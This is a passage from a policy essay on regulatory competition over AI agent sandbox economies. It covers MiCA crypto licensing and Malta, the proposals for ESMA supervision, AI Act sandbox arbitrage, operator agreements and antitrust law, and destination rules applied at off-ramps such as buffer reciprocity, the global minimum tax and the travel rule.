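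A company applies for a licence from the authority of one EU member state. It must have its registered office and do some of its business in that state, be managed from within the EU, and have at least one director who lives in the EU. Once it has the licence, it can serve other countries without their authorities examining it again, which lawyers call passporting. It tells the authority that licensed it which countries it wants to serve, and it can start in them within about two weeks.

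MiCA therefore works like a destination rule, because whether it applies depends on where customers are located. But a company can still choose which EU country's authority applies it. The text is the same in every member state, but authorities differ in staffing, how hard they question applicants and how quickly they decide.

The incentives resemble those in the operators' game. The authority's country gets the jobs and fees, while most of the harm from a bad licence falls elsewhere. For example, about one in 800 people in the EU lives in Malta. If an exchange licensed there failed, and its customers were spread evenly across the EU's population, about 799 of every 800 victims would live in other countries.

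Malta has been keen to attract these companies. It adopted its own crypto licensing law in 2018, and OKX, whose agent marketplace opened in June, got its MiCA licence there. In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed how Malta's regulator, the MFSA, had licensed one crypto company. The review's recommendations are relevant to all the national authorities that issue MiCA licences, according to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*.

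Business Now reports that Malta's regulator, the MFSA, fully met expectations on staffing and organisation and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on licensing. Several "material issues" were unresolved when the company received its licence. An authority has the most power over an applicant just before approving it, and Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers could not see why the MFSA had not used the application to make the company fix key problems first.

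In its response, MFSA (2025) stressed that it was "largely meeting expectations" and described Malta as a leading jurisdiction for digital assets. Both accounts fit the ratings. The review found a weakness in licensing, the one stage where a mistake gives a firm access to the whole EU market. However, it covered one licence and did not show that the company chose Malta for an easier examination or that anyone lost money.

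### The fight over a central supervisor

In September 2025 the market regulators of France, Italy and Austria called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly, and the French regulator said it might refuse to accept some licences issued in other member states. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision to ESMA as part of a wider package on financial markets.

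The European Central Bank backed the idea in its financial stability review of 18 November 2026. It wants ESMA to license, supervise and punish crypto providers across the EU (CryptoDesk, *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision*, 2026). Maldonado reads the proposal as covering every provider (*El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA*, 2026).

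National governments want less central supervision. Their finance ministers agreed a position on 9 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen Europe's capital markets. Under it, ESMA would supervise an estimated ten to fifteen crypto companies, according to Mulder (2026) in *EU Friday*. Mulder, a lobbyist who plainly wanted more, notes that a board of national authorities could still pause most of the decisions moving to ESMA's new executive board. Every member state, including Malta, has a seat on the national authorities' board.

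The European Parliament's economic committee has taken a similar position on which companies should move to ESMA supervision. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026) reports that the committee voted 38 to 8 in early December for ESMA to supervise "significant" crypto providers. National authorities would keep some duties while ESMA hires staff. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a final text, so national authorities remain in charge for now.

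If the final law follows either position, big exchanges will gain nothing by seeking an easy national regulator, but small ones still could. In Kanbur and Keen's model, the small country undercuts the large one, and a small authority could keep competing for small companies. The definition of "significant" will also matter. Binance operated through dozens of legally separate companies, and an exchange organized that way could easily stay under a threshold that counted each company separately.

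A central supervisor would also have drawbacks. It would be further from the companies it watches, and if it made a bad decision, no better national authority could catch the error. That risk has to be weighed against the risk in the present system, where the weakest of 27 authorities can admit a company to the whole market.

### Shopping among AI regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act could create a similar choice for AI developers. As adopted in 2024, it gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to set up a regulatory sandbox. These supervised trials are mainly for high-risk systems not yet on sale, such as software that screens job applicants.

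In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that developers may engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by applying to whichever national authority seems least demanding. Authorities could interpret the same legal duty differently because the Act contains little detail on how sandboxes should run, and countries had to begin designing them before the Commission had issued detailed rules. Ahern also worries that an authority eager to look friendly to technology could end up serving the companies it oversees.

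This forecast is based on the wording of the law and on experience with financial technology. When Ahern surveyed the member states in mid-2025, only Spain had a trial running, and it had accepted 12 of 44 applicants.

Developers may not have much to gain from shopping around. A company that finishes a trial gets a report, which the bodies that check AI systems must take into account favourably, but it doesn't get a certificate of compliance. Following the agreed plan in good faith protects it from fines under the AI Act, but other laws still apply, and it remains liable for harm to third parties. Ahern thinks many large companies may skip the trials and rely on technical standards and their own lawyers.

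Low demand could push countries to compete for applicants. Some of that competition would be harmless or useful, such as offering computing power, artificial test data or quick answers to applications. If those offers attracted no one, an authority could ask applicants less demanding questions.

Ahern wants to keep the national trials rather than replace them with a central one. She wants the Commission to set common rules and guidance quickly, and national authorities to coordinate through the AI Board, where every member state has a representative. The Act already allows the Commission to make sure that taking part in a trial has the same legal effect throughout the EU.

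Common standards for running the trials and writing the reports would need to be in place before reports from any country count equally everywhere, or at least by the same time. Otherwise, a report from the most lenient authority becomes as valuable as one from the strictest, and developers have more reason to seek it. MiCA licences have that problem now. Xiong and colleagues similarly want reputations to be reliable on each blockchain before scores can move between them.

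## Agreements among operators and the law on cartels

Operators could try to stop a race toward openness without waiting for a government, by promising one another to keep conversion tight. In the operators' game, two equal operators would each earn 1.02 a month at an openness of 0.2, compared with 0.84 at 0.8. But an operator that breaks the promise while its rival keeps it earns 1.20. There seems to be no documented agreement of this kind between agent sandbox operators. The figures below extend the same invented game, and the evidence comes from bank regulation, technical standards and competition law.

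### When a promise holds

Suppose the operators choose their openness every month, and each goes to 0.8 for good once it catches the other in a breach. A breach then gains 0.18 in the first month and costs 0.18 in every later month. How much the later months matter depends on the discount factor *d*, which is what a unit of profit next month is worth today. Keeping the promise pays if *d* is at least

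(1.20 − 1.02)/(1.20 − 0.84) = 0.5

Most businesses value next month more than that. Even an operator facing 1% monthly interest and a 10% monthly chance of closing has a *d* of about 0.89.

If the operators are the same size and would stop short of full openness on their own, the threshold stays at 0.5 regardless of how strong the diversion effect is. When deployers move more readily, an operator gains more from a breach, but the race that follows is worse by the same amount. Differences in size matter more. The small operator described earlier, with a quarter of its rival's business, earns more in the race than under the agreement, so the prospect of returning to the race does not deter it from a breach.

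Slow detection is a bigger problem. If a breach goes unnoticed for *L* months, the operator that broke the promise collects 1.20 a month during that time, and the promise holds only if *d* to the power *L* is at least 0.5. A six-month delay requires a *d* of about 0.89, so the operator with a one-in-ten chance of closing would only just keep the promise. A year's delay requires 0.94.

Operators that cannot detect breaches quickly could still make a weaker agreement. When *d*^*L* is below 0.5, the lowest openness they can sustain is 0.8 − 1.2*d*^*L*. With a *d* of 0.89 and a year's delay, that is about 0.5. Each operator would then earn about 0.98, still well above what it earns in the race.

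### Secret rebates and side channels

A published conversion rule is easy to check, so an operator that wanted to cheat without being caught would follow the rule and cheat in other ways. It could refund fees to its biggest deployers, call part of their earnings a marketing grant, skip their identity checks, or buy back their leftover credits through another company. Binance quietly made similar exceptions for its best American customers.

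Small breaches are the hardest to catch. An operator that secretly raises its openness from 0.2 to 0.3 gains 0.055 a month, almost a third of the gain from a full breach. Its rival loses less than 6% of its business, compared with 35% in a full breach, and could easily mistake the loss for an ordinary bad month.

If operators punish every bad month, they will sometimes start a race when nobody has cheated, but if they let bad months pass, cheating becomes profitable. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that companies in this position may need occasional price wars to deter cheating, even though everyone knows that the war began with a fall in demand. Fake trading volume would make it even harder to tell whether someone had cheated.

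### Operators that never sign

An agreement may also have to withstand competition from operators outside it. In a market of five equal operators, each outsider chooses 0.8 and takes another 0.09 a month from every member that keeps to 0.2. The members could respond by raising their ceiling, and the table also gives the ceiling that would be best for them.

| Outsiders | Member's profit at 0.2 | Members' best ceiling | Member's profit at that ceiling | Outsider's profit at that ceiling |
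|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1.020 | – |
| One | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.941 | 1.110 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.885 | 0.975 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.851 | 0.885 |

With one outsider, members that stay at 0.2 still earn more than the 0.84 they would get in a full race. With two outsiders, they earn no more than that, though a looser ceiling would leave them slightly ahead.

If the others keep their ceiling at 0.2, any member also gains 0.18 a month by leaving, however many have already left. If the others raise it to the level that is now best for them, the first operator to leave gains 0.09 a month, the second about 0.03 and the third nothing. So without threats, an agreement among all five would tend to shrink to three members with a ceiling of 0.5.

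The members could threaten to abandon the agreement completely if anyone leaves. With five patient operators and quick detection, that threat would be enough to keep everyone in, but only if they believe it. They have reason to doubt it, because after the first departure the remaining four would earn 0.94 by staying together and 0.84 by carrying out the threat.

### When regulators accept a common rule

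National bank regulators have had to decide whether to replace their own rules with shared ones. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) models that decision, and *Governance and Policy Challenges* (Dell'Ariccia, 2016) explains the model in the context of the euro area's banking union.

Each regulator cares about the safety and profits of its own country's banks. Tighter rules make these banks safer but less profitable. The rules also make foreign banks safer, because foreign banks do business with the regulated ones. A national regulator has no reason to count this benefit, but it does count the business its banks would lose to foreign competitors. Both effects lead regulators to set standards that are too low.

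A union would take both effects into account, but it must apply one rule to countries with different needs. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), an earlier version of the work, finds that the gain from a union grows as banking markets become more integrated, and that the loss from sharing one rule shrinks as the countries become more alike. The operators' game gives a similar result for integration. An agreement is worth 0.045 to each operator when the diversion effect is 0.3, and four times as much when it is 0.6.

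Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also found that every country will prefer the union only if the common standard is stricter than the strictest country's own. An example from the game shows why. Suppose one operator's costs of openness are 25% higher than its rival's. Acting alone, it chooses an openness of 0.64 and the rival chooses 0.8. A common rule would end the rival's advantage from being looser, so the rival gains from an agreement only if the common ceiling is below about 0.61, which requires the stricter operator to tighten as well. If the stricter operator's costs are double the rival's, no common ceiling works, because the rival earns 1.08 in the race and could get at most 1.02 from an agreement.

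Third countries make a union harder to form, because its members would lose business to banks outside it. Once the union exists, outsiders also have less reason to join, because they get some of the benefit of its members' tighter standards without following the rule. Dell'Ariccia therefore doubts that a partial union will naturally grow into a full one. An agreement that begins with a few sandbox operators might not grow either.

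An agreement may depend most on its strictest member. In *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis modelled regulators that want both stability and growth. The regulators were more likely to compete by loosening their rules when the more cautious one came to care more about growth, but not when the growth-minded one did. If the same is true of sandboxes, a new owner or a bad year at the strictest operator would be more worrying than another lax competitor.

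### Forms an agreement could take

The simplest agreement is a shared minimum rule, which caps how open each member may be but lets any member be stricter. The cap would have to cover every setting of a conversion rule, which gives members more to argue about and monitor.

Under certification, an operator that follows the rule gets a mark to show customers. The penalty for a breach is losing the mark, which doesn't draw the other operators into a race. In the game, a mark worth 0.18 a month would make following the rule worthwhile without any threats. That value has to come from customers, though, and operators would be tempted to choose a lenient certifier.

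Audited reporting shortens the delay in detection. If an auditor catches breaches within one month instead of six, the required *d* falls from 0.89 to 0.5. An auditor with access to several operators' accounts could also see both sides of the trade in worthless reports, in which two deployers swap credits on a strict platform for credits on an open one.

The auditor should collect the records itself. Dell'Ariccia describes a model by Carletti and colleagues in which local supervisors inspect banks and pass what they learn to a tougher central agency. If the two disagree enough, the local supervisors may avoid looking, because anything they find could lead to a decision they dislike. The central agency can then have less accurate information than if supervision had stayed local. An operator's own compliance staff would have the same reason to avoid examining a profitable deployer too closely.

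### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a bigger role for government, which would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators would develop ways to achieve those results and apply for licences. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch.

Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and industry standards bodies lack the authority to settle political questions. In its standard on managing AI systems, the International Organization for Standardization tells businesses to adopt objectives such as fairness but leaves them to decide what those objectives mean in practice. A conversion rule raises a similar political question, because someone has to decide how much fraud against strangers is acceptable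 in return for higher payouts to deployers.

Under the proposal, deployers would choose an operator and operators would choose a regulator, which adds a second level of venue shopping. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency. Any regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence. That works only if the government can measure the results and is willing to close down a popular regulator.

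How the government pays the regulators also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) simulated 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, all of which tend to copy more successful peers. A good regulator catches 60% of companies that neglect safety. A poor one catches none but saves a cost of 1 for each company it oversees. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave.

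In one version, the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. Good regulators then scare companies into behaving, catch nobody and lose money. These regulators stop investing, and the companies go back to neglecting safety. In the other version, the government pays 1.2 whether or not a regulator catches anyone, but takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed something. A good regulator with well-behaved companies now earns 0.2. A poor one loses its payment because companies take advantage of it. Many regulators choose to be good, though some still lapse.

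Bova and colleagues also compared this system of private regulators with a government agency that does the inspections itself and catches just as many companies. The agency stopped all the unsafe behaviour that society would want stopped. It also slowed many companies whose risks were worth taking, which the private regulators did less often. The comparison assumes that the agency always inspects at full strength, whatever it learns.

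The payment scheme works only if the government can later find out what the regulators missed, even though it hired them partly because its own technical ability was limited. This may be easier for fraud than for other dangers of AI, since victims complain and payments leave records. A government could pay a sandbox's regulator a monthly fee and reclaim it when investigators trace stolen money to an agent that the regulator should have stopped.

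*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places licensed regulators on a range from self-governance to government mandates with penalties. Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators enforce both companies' voluntary agreements and government targets. They warn that voluntary agreements don't account for harm to outsiders. The agreement in the operators' game has the same problem.

### What agent companies have agreed so far

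By late 2026, rival AI companies have agreed on a lot, mainly about how agents communicate. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that companies have largely settled on the Agent2Agent protocol for messages and the Model Context Protocol for tools. They have not agreed on how an agent proves who it is or whom it acts for. The most downloaded identity system, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, shows which agent is making a request but not on whose behalf. Edwards, who runs two companies in this field, also finds that the most heavily announced standards are often not the ones people use.

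The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, started in late 2025 with three projects and had ten by October 2026. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* describes the four newest. OpenAI contributed a common format for requests to AI models, Anthropic a format for packaging instructions and scripts, and Hugging Face an environment for training agents. Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which isolates untrusted code that agents write and is unrelated to sandbox economies.

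Other groups deal with shopping and payments:

- Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are writing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).
- Ant International, Visa and Mastercard want their agent payment systems to work together, as McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports.
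- The stablecoin company Rain, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other firms have formed an alliance to standardise authorisation and risk management for agent payments, according to Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.

None of these groups appears to have agreed on a limit to what deployers may withdraw. The alliance Adams describes is the most likely to address this, because a rule on risky payments could also cover withdrawals.

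Some of the work would make it easier to leave a strict sandbox. In Interoperable Context, a letter updated in December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion say that businesses should be able to switch agents without rewriting their instructions, skills and documents. That would lower *S*, the switching cost in the deployer's formula.

The agreement on a common message format more or less enforces itself, because a company that abandons the format cuts itself off from everyone else's agents. An operator would gain deployers by abandoning a conversion ceiling, so cooperation on formats does not show that operators could also agree on conversion.

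### Why a joint cap looks like a cartel

Even an agreement that operators could enforce might be illegal. A deployer with no use for leftover credits loses three quarters of its pay if operators cut the convertible share from 80% to 20%. An agreement to make that cut would look to a competition authority like competitors agreeing on what they pay.

American courts condemn agreements to fix prices without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the effects on competition. Courts might still treat the ceiling as price-fixing if operators called it a payment term. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free credit, and the Supreme Court treated this as price-fixing. Courts could view an agreement among operators to delay withdrawals by 30 days the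 same way.

*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) is a closer match because it concerned a joint limit on what an organisation's members could give the people who earned them money. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) capped the education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships, that American colleges could offer athletes. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order lifting those caps. The Court applied the rule of reason because sports leagues need some common rules, which gives operators some hope of avoiding automatic condemnation.

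The rule of reason has three steps. In the first, challengers must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The NCAA had accepted that its members had the power to hold down athletes' pay and that the caps did so. Deployers could make a similar case if the agreement covered most of the market. In the game, a joint ceiling of 0.2 lowers each operator's volume of business from 1.16 to 1.04 and raises its profit from 0.84 to 1.02. Cartels usually reduce business and raise profit too, although the extra profit here comes from lower fraud costs.

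The operators would then have to show that the agreement helps competition. They might argue that customers trust strict sandboxes more and so use them more. Showing that it protects third parties would not be enough. In *Alston*, the Court said it had repeatedly refused to accept other social goals as an excuse for restraining competition. It cited a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court had ruled that the law does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

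Even if the operators passed that step, deployers could win by showing that a less restrictive rule would work about as well. They would probably suggest identity checks, compensation for victims, or delays limited to suspicious withdrawals. A permanent cap on everyone's earnings would be hard to justify given those alternatives.

The order in *Alston* let each athletic conference, a group of colleges that play each other, set its own limits. It barred only limits set by the NCAA or by conferences acting together. By the same reasoning, a single operator may be as strict as it likes, and a small group with little market power would face less legal risk than the whole industry. But in the table above, small groups lose the most to outsiders.

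### The tests for standards

Operators might present their rule as a safety standard. American courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards and look at how the group reached its decision. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members, who helped vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. Courts would be similarly suspicious of a conversion standard written by the largest operators if small rivals found it especially costly.

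A 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must judge their conduct under the rule of reason, and if the bodies notify the authorities, damages are limited to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law does not protect the companies that take part in setting the standards, and it does not cover price-fixing.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors normally treat a standard as harmless if anyone affected can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and others can use it on fair terms. A common format for publishing conversion terms could meet these conditions, but a binding ceiling could not, because it works only if members have to comply.

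Operators could still ask for an exemption under EU law. They would have to show that the agreement brings economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The second condition is the difficult one because, although the guidelines allow benefits to wider society to count, the customers harmed by the agreement must be among those who benefit and gain enough to make up for their loss. Here the customers are the deployers, who would lose part of their pay every month, and most of the people saved from fraud would not be deployers.

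The EU's Court of Justice has also allowed restrictions that serve a legitimate public purpose, such as rules against doping in sport. In December 2023 it ruled that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. To rely on it, operators would therefore have to persuade a court that the object of a cap on payouts was to prevent fraud.

Sharing information also carries some legal risk, because competitors that see each other's prices and customers can use the information to collude. An independent auditor could reduce this risk by keeping the records confidential and reporting only whether each operator followed the rule.

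### Whether to make an exception for safety

Supporters of an exemption argue that competition law protects people inside a market, while spillover harm falls on people outside it. An operator that wants to be stricter may be unable to afford it alone, and the law may forbid it from agreeing on stricter terms with other operators. Even if a court would eventually approve such an agreement, few companies will risk years of litigation to find out.

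The US Defense Production Act offers a precedent for a supervised exception. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose, and the agreements expire unless the government renews them. In 2020, medical suppliers used one to coordinate during the pandemic.

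The main argument against an exemption is that operators would want the agreement even if it made nobody safer. In the game, each operator gains 0.18 a month from it, not counting the harm to outsiders. A court could not easily tell whether the gain in safety outweighed the loss to deployers.

Companies have also used technical cooperation to avoid improving their products. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing, in talks with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Operators with a shared conversion rule could likewise agree to do no more than the rule requires, even where a better fraud check is available.

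An exemption for fraud checks and independent audits would therefore be easier to justify than one for a cap on payouts, because those measures address the harm more directly and take less from honest deployers. If a cap is needed, a public body should set it, because it can consider both the deployers' losses and the safety of strangers, and it can bind operators that would never sign an agreement. Competing operators may lobby together for such a cap, since American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government, even when the companies would profit from the result.

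## Checks where agent earnings enter the human economy

Many sandbox operators will be abroad, so a public body that wants to cap the conversion of balances into ordinary money can more easily apply the cap to the off-ramps that convert them. Off-ramps usually need a licence or a bank account in the countries where they pay people. A destination rule sets the same limit at the off-ramp whichever sandbox a balance came from, so a lenient operator has less to offer deployers.

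No country appears to have such a rule for agent earnings. The nearest working examples come from bank regulation, company tax and crypto transfers.

### How the deployer's choice changes

The table adds two invented versions of a destination rule to the earlier comparison between a strict platform (100 a month earned, 30% convertible) and an open one (80 earned, 90% convertible, but only an 80% chance of being paid). For now, we assume that leftover credits and any money that has left a sandbox but can't pass the off-ramp are worthless.

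| Limit at the off-ramp | Return on the strict platform | Return on the open platform | Gain from adding a second copy on the open platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| 30% of what an agent earns | 29.7 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 30 a month for each deployer | 29.7 | 24.0 | 0.24 |

Under either limit, the deployer stays on the strict platform even if moving is free. The deployer now chooses between platforms based on their customers and reliability. The monthly limit also removes almost all the benefit of running a second copy of the agent on another platform (multi-homing), because that copy only helps when the strict operator fails to pay.

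Operators also lose their reason to compete on conversion. In the diversion market of the operators' game, with a ceiling of 0.2 at the off-ramp, looser terms attract nobody and still cost the operator money. Both operators stop at 0.2 and earn 1.02 each, the same as under an agreement, but without needing to trust each other or persuade outsiders to sign.

An off-ramp needs different information to apply each limit. For the 30% share, it has to know what the agent earned, and a lenient operator could lie about that. If the operator reported 240 instead of 80, its deployer could convert the whole 72 that the platform lets out. For the monthly limit, the off-ramp has to recognise the money as agent earnings and know how much the same deployer has already converted elsewhere. Otherwise a deployer with accounts at five off-ramps could take out 150. The off-ramp doesn't need to know which sandbox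 the money came from to apply this limit.

### Bank buffers that follow the loan

When lending in a country grows too fast, its regulator can make banks hold more of their shareholders' money against losses, a requirement called the countercyclical capital buffer. If it covered only banks the country supervises, foreign banks could lend there with a smaller buffer and take business from local ones. The ECB (2019) explains that when a foreign bank lends directly from abroad or through a branch, its home country's supervisor is responsible for those loans.

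Reciprocity means that the home supervisor applies the other country's requirement to those loans. *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a guide from the Bank for International Settlements, defines a bank's buffer as the average of the buffers in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. A bank with 60% of its loans in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% in a country with none has a buffer of 1.2%, wherever its head office is.

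Booking the loans through an office in a third country shouldn't help either. In *Capital Buffers*, the United Arab Emirates' central bank tells banks to go by the country of the loan's guarantor if they can, rather than the country where they booked the loan.

This reciprocity is compulsory for internationally active banks, but only up to a buffer of 2.5%. Above that, according to the BIS, the higher rate still binds domestic banks and foreign banks' local subsidiaries, but other countries don't have to apply it. *Voluntary reciprocity of macroprudential measures* (Baptista, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that no EU authority has ever set a buffer above 2.5%.

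For many other measures that protect the banking system as a whole, reciprocity in the EU is voluntary. A country asks the European Systemic Risk Board to recommend that others copy its measure, and they either copy it or explain why not. The board made 28 such recommendations by the end of 2025, including changes to earlier measures and removals. In the first two years, 13 of 28 member states fully complied by copying the recommended measures. Between mid-2021 and mid-2023, all 30 countries assessed got the top grade for compliance.

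Baptista and colleagues also surveyed the authorities involved, and 25 responded. Their most common complaint was missing data, because banks' standard reports often don't show which loans a measure covers. Some also said that little happens to an authority that fails to comply. Off-ramps would have a worse data problem, since they have no standard way to tell an agent's earnings from other crypto balances.

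Reciprocity reduces what regulators gain from being lax. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, national regulators set standards too low partly because strict rules make their own banks lose business to foreign banks. If foreign banks have to follow the same rule on the same loans, a regulator can tighten it without giving them that advantage. The regulator also has a good reason to get the buffer right, because a lending bust does much of its damage in the borrowers' country.

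That second incentive would be weaker for sandboxes. An agent's earnings arrive where its deployer lives, but the people it defrauds may live anywhere. A country with many deployers and few victims might prefer a loose limit. Countries where the victims live would want a strict one, but the deployer may never use an off-ramp there.

The timing would have to differ as well. Regulators announce increases in the buffer up to 12 months ahead so that banks can adjust. If a country gave deployers a year's notice of a tighter conversion limit, many would cash out before it took effect.

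### A tax that another country can collect

The global minimum tax shows how countries can deal with a jurisdiction that doesn't want to be strict. Under a 2021 agreement, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate.

Suppose such a group makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and equipment, it owes a top-up of €10 million. According to the *Global Minimum Tax Implementation Toolkit* (2026) from the OECD, which coordinates the agreement, the low-tax country can collect this itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, another country that applies the rules can, usually the one where the group's parent company is based. The group pays €15 million either way, so the low rate no longer attracts it, and a low-tax country that does nothing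 forgoes €10 million in revenue.

Low-tax countries have responded by collecting the top-up tax themselves. Ireland expects its tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times (2026). Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027, according to *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027* (Ata, 2026).

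Most companies seem to have stayed in Guernsey despite the tax increase. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times interview in which the island's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the increase. The treasury lead has an interest in reporting a low figure, and an Oxford tax researcher told the same newspaper that the longer-term effects would only become clear over the next few years.

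The global minimum tax has wide but incomplete coverage. CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026) reported in January that more than 65 countries had begun implementing the agreement. By May, the OECD's register listed 44 countries with a recognised rule for collecting the top-up tax from a parent company, according to PwC's *OECD attempts to address global minimum tax compliance concerns*.

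The biggest gap opened in January 2026, when the countries involved agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect top-up tax. EY (2026) sets out the terms. These groups still owe domestic top-up taxes, and the United States is the only country whose tax system has qualified its companies for the exemption. If the group in the example were American and the low-tax country had no domestic top-up tax, no other country would collect the €10 million from its parent, though the United States taxes foreign profits under its own rules. Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* warns that other countries may now seek similar relief.

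Competition can also continue in other forms. Speck asks whether countries will start to compete through tax incentives, and the January agreement treats some incentives tied to real activity favourably. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that companies are complying with the tax but restructuring, and in some cases sidestepping its intent.

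A sandbox rule could copy the top-up by charging withdrawals. For example, a country could require 10% of every withdrawal to go into a fund for fraud victims, with credit for anything the operator has already set aside. A deployer that withdraws $320 would then contribute $32, whichever sandbox its agent worked in. An operator without a fund would gain no advantage over one that had set aside the full 10%, so it might as well start its own. Unlike a flat monthly limit, this charge works only if the off-ramp knows which sandbox the money came from and can trust that operator's accounts.

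A size threshold like the €750 million one would also be easier to avoid. The tax adds up a whole group's revenue, and large groups publish accounts. But a deployer could run its agents through a hundred small companies, and an off-ramp might not discover that they have the same owner.

### Names attached to crypto transfers

The travel rule could help with that. It requires crypto companies to collect and keep the names and account details of a transfer's sender and recipient, and to send them along with the money. Banks already do this for wire transfers. The rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

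If the law treats a sandbox operator as a crypto company, the operator would have to send the bookkeeper's name and account details with each withdrawal to an exchange. The exchange would know which sandbox had sent the money. But if the bookkeeper first moved the tokens to a private wallet and sent them to the exchange a week later, they would arrive without any message from the sandbox.

Most countries that allow crypto companies have now passed a travel rule law. In a survey by FATF (2026), 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question had done so, or 83%, up from 73% a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from a drop in respondents, since the number of jurisdictions with a law rose only from 85 to 91. Those 91 make up 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network, though some of the others ban crypto companies.

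Enforcement is much weaker. Of those 91 jurisdictions, 55 had not issued findings or taken any other supervisory action on the rule. The survey relies on governments' own answers. Assessors who examined 149 jurisdictions found that only 43 met or mostly met the standard for preventive measures, which covers the travel rule and other duties. Some of those assessments may predate recent laws.

The rule doesn't cover transfers between two private wallets, because no company is there to apply it. FATF found that 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that had rated such transfers considered them high risk. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect figures on the size of this trade, so nobody knows what share of crypto falls outside the rule through such transfers.

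### Shops and banks that turn agents away

Some companies already control agents at the destination, but mainly when agents try to spend or move money. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) describes two cases. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop on other companies' websites. Amazon blocked it two weeks later, saying that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta replied that users approve every transaction and that Muse cannot see their passwords or payment details, but Amazon had no way to check that approval. In the second case, JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from customers' accounts.

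Proof, an identity company in Boston, wants to solve this with a protocol called x401. Before approving a transaction, a website can use x401 to require proof of whom the agent represents, backed by a government identity document and a biometric signature. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth identifies only the agent.

| Check | What it can establish | What it reveals about where the money was earned |
|---|---|---|
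| Amazon's block | That software is using the site, if Amazon detects it | Nothing |
| JPMorgan's ban | That no outside agent has permission to use the account | Nothing, and deployers can still receive money themselves |
| Web Bot Auth | Which agent is making the request | Nothing |
| x401 | Which person the agent represents | Nothing directly |
| Travel rule message | Who sent and received a transfer | The last company to send it, which may be a sandbox operator |
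| Blockchain tracing | Which wallets the tokens passed through | Possibly the sandbox, if its wallets are known and the trail is unbroken |

None of these checks shows whether an agent earned the money honestly, or even whether an agent earned it at all. A record signed by the sandbox operator could show both, but a lenient operator has reason to sign records whether or not they are accurate.

x401 might still be useful for a monthly limit, because that limit depends on who the deployer is and not on where the agent worked. If off-ramps checked deployers in the same way and shared the totals, they could stop one person from using five accounts to convert five times the limit. They would need a secure way to share those totals, and Daodu describes nothing of the kind. A deployer could also recruit friends to cash out for it, as money launderers already do with bank accounts.

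### Payment that never reaches an off-ramp

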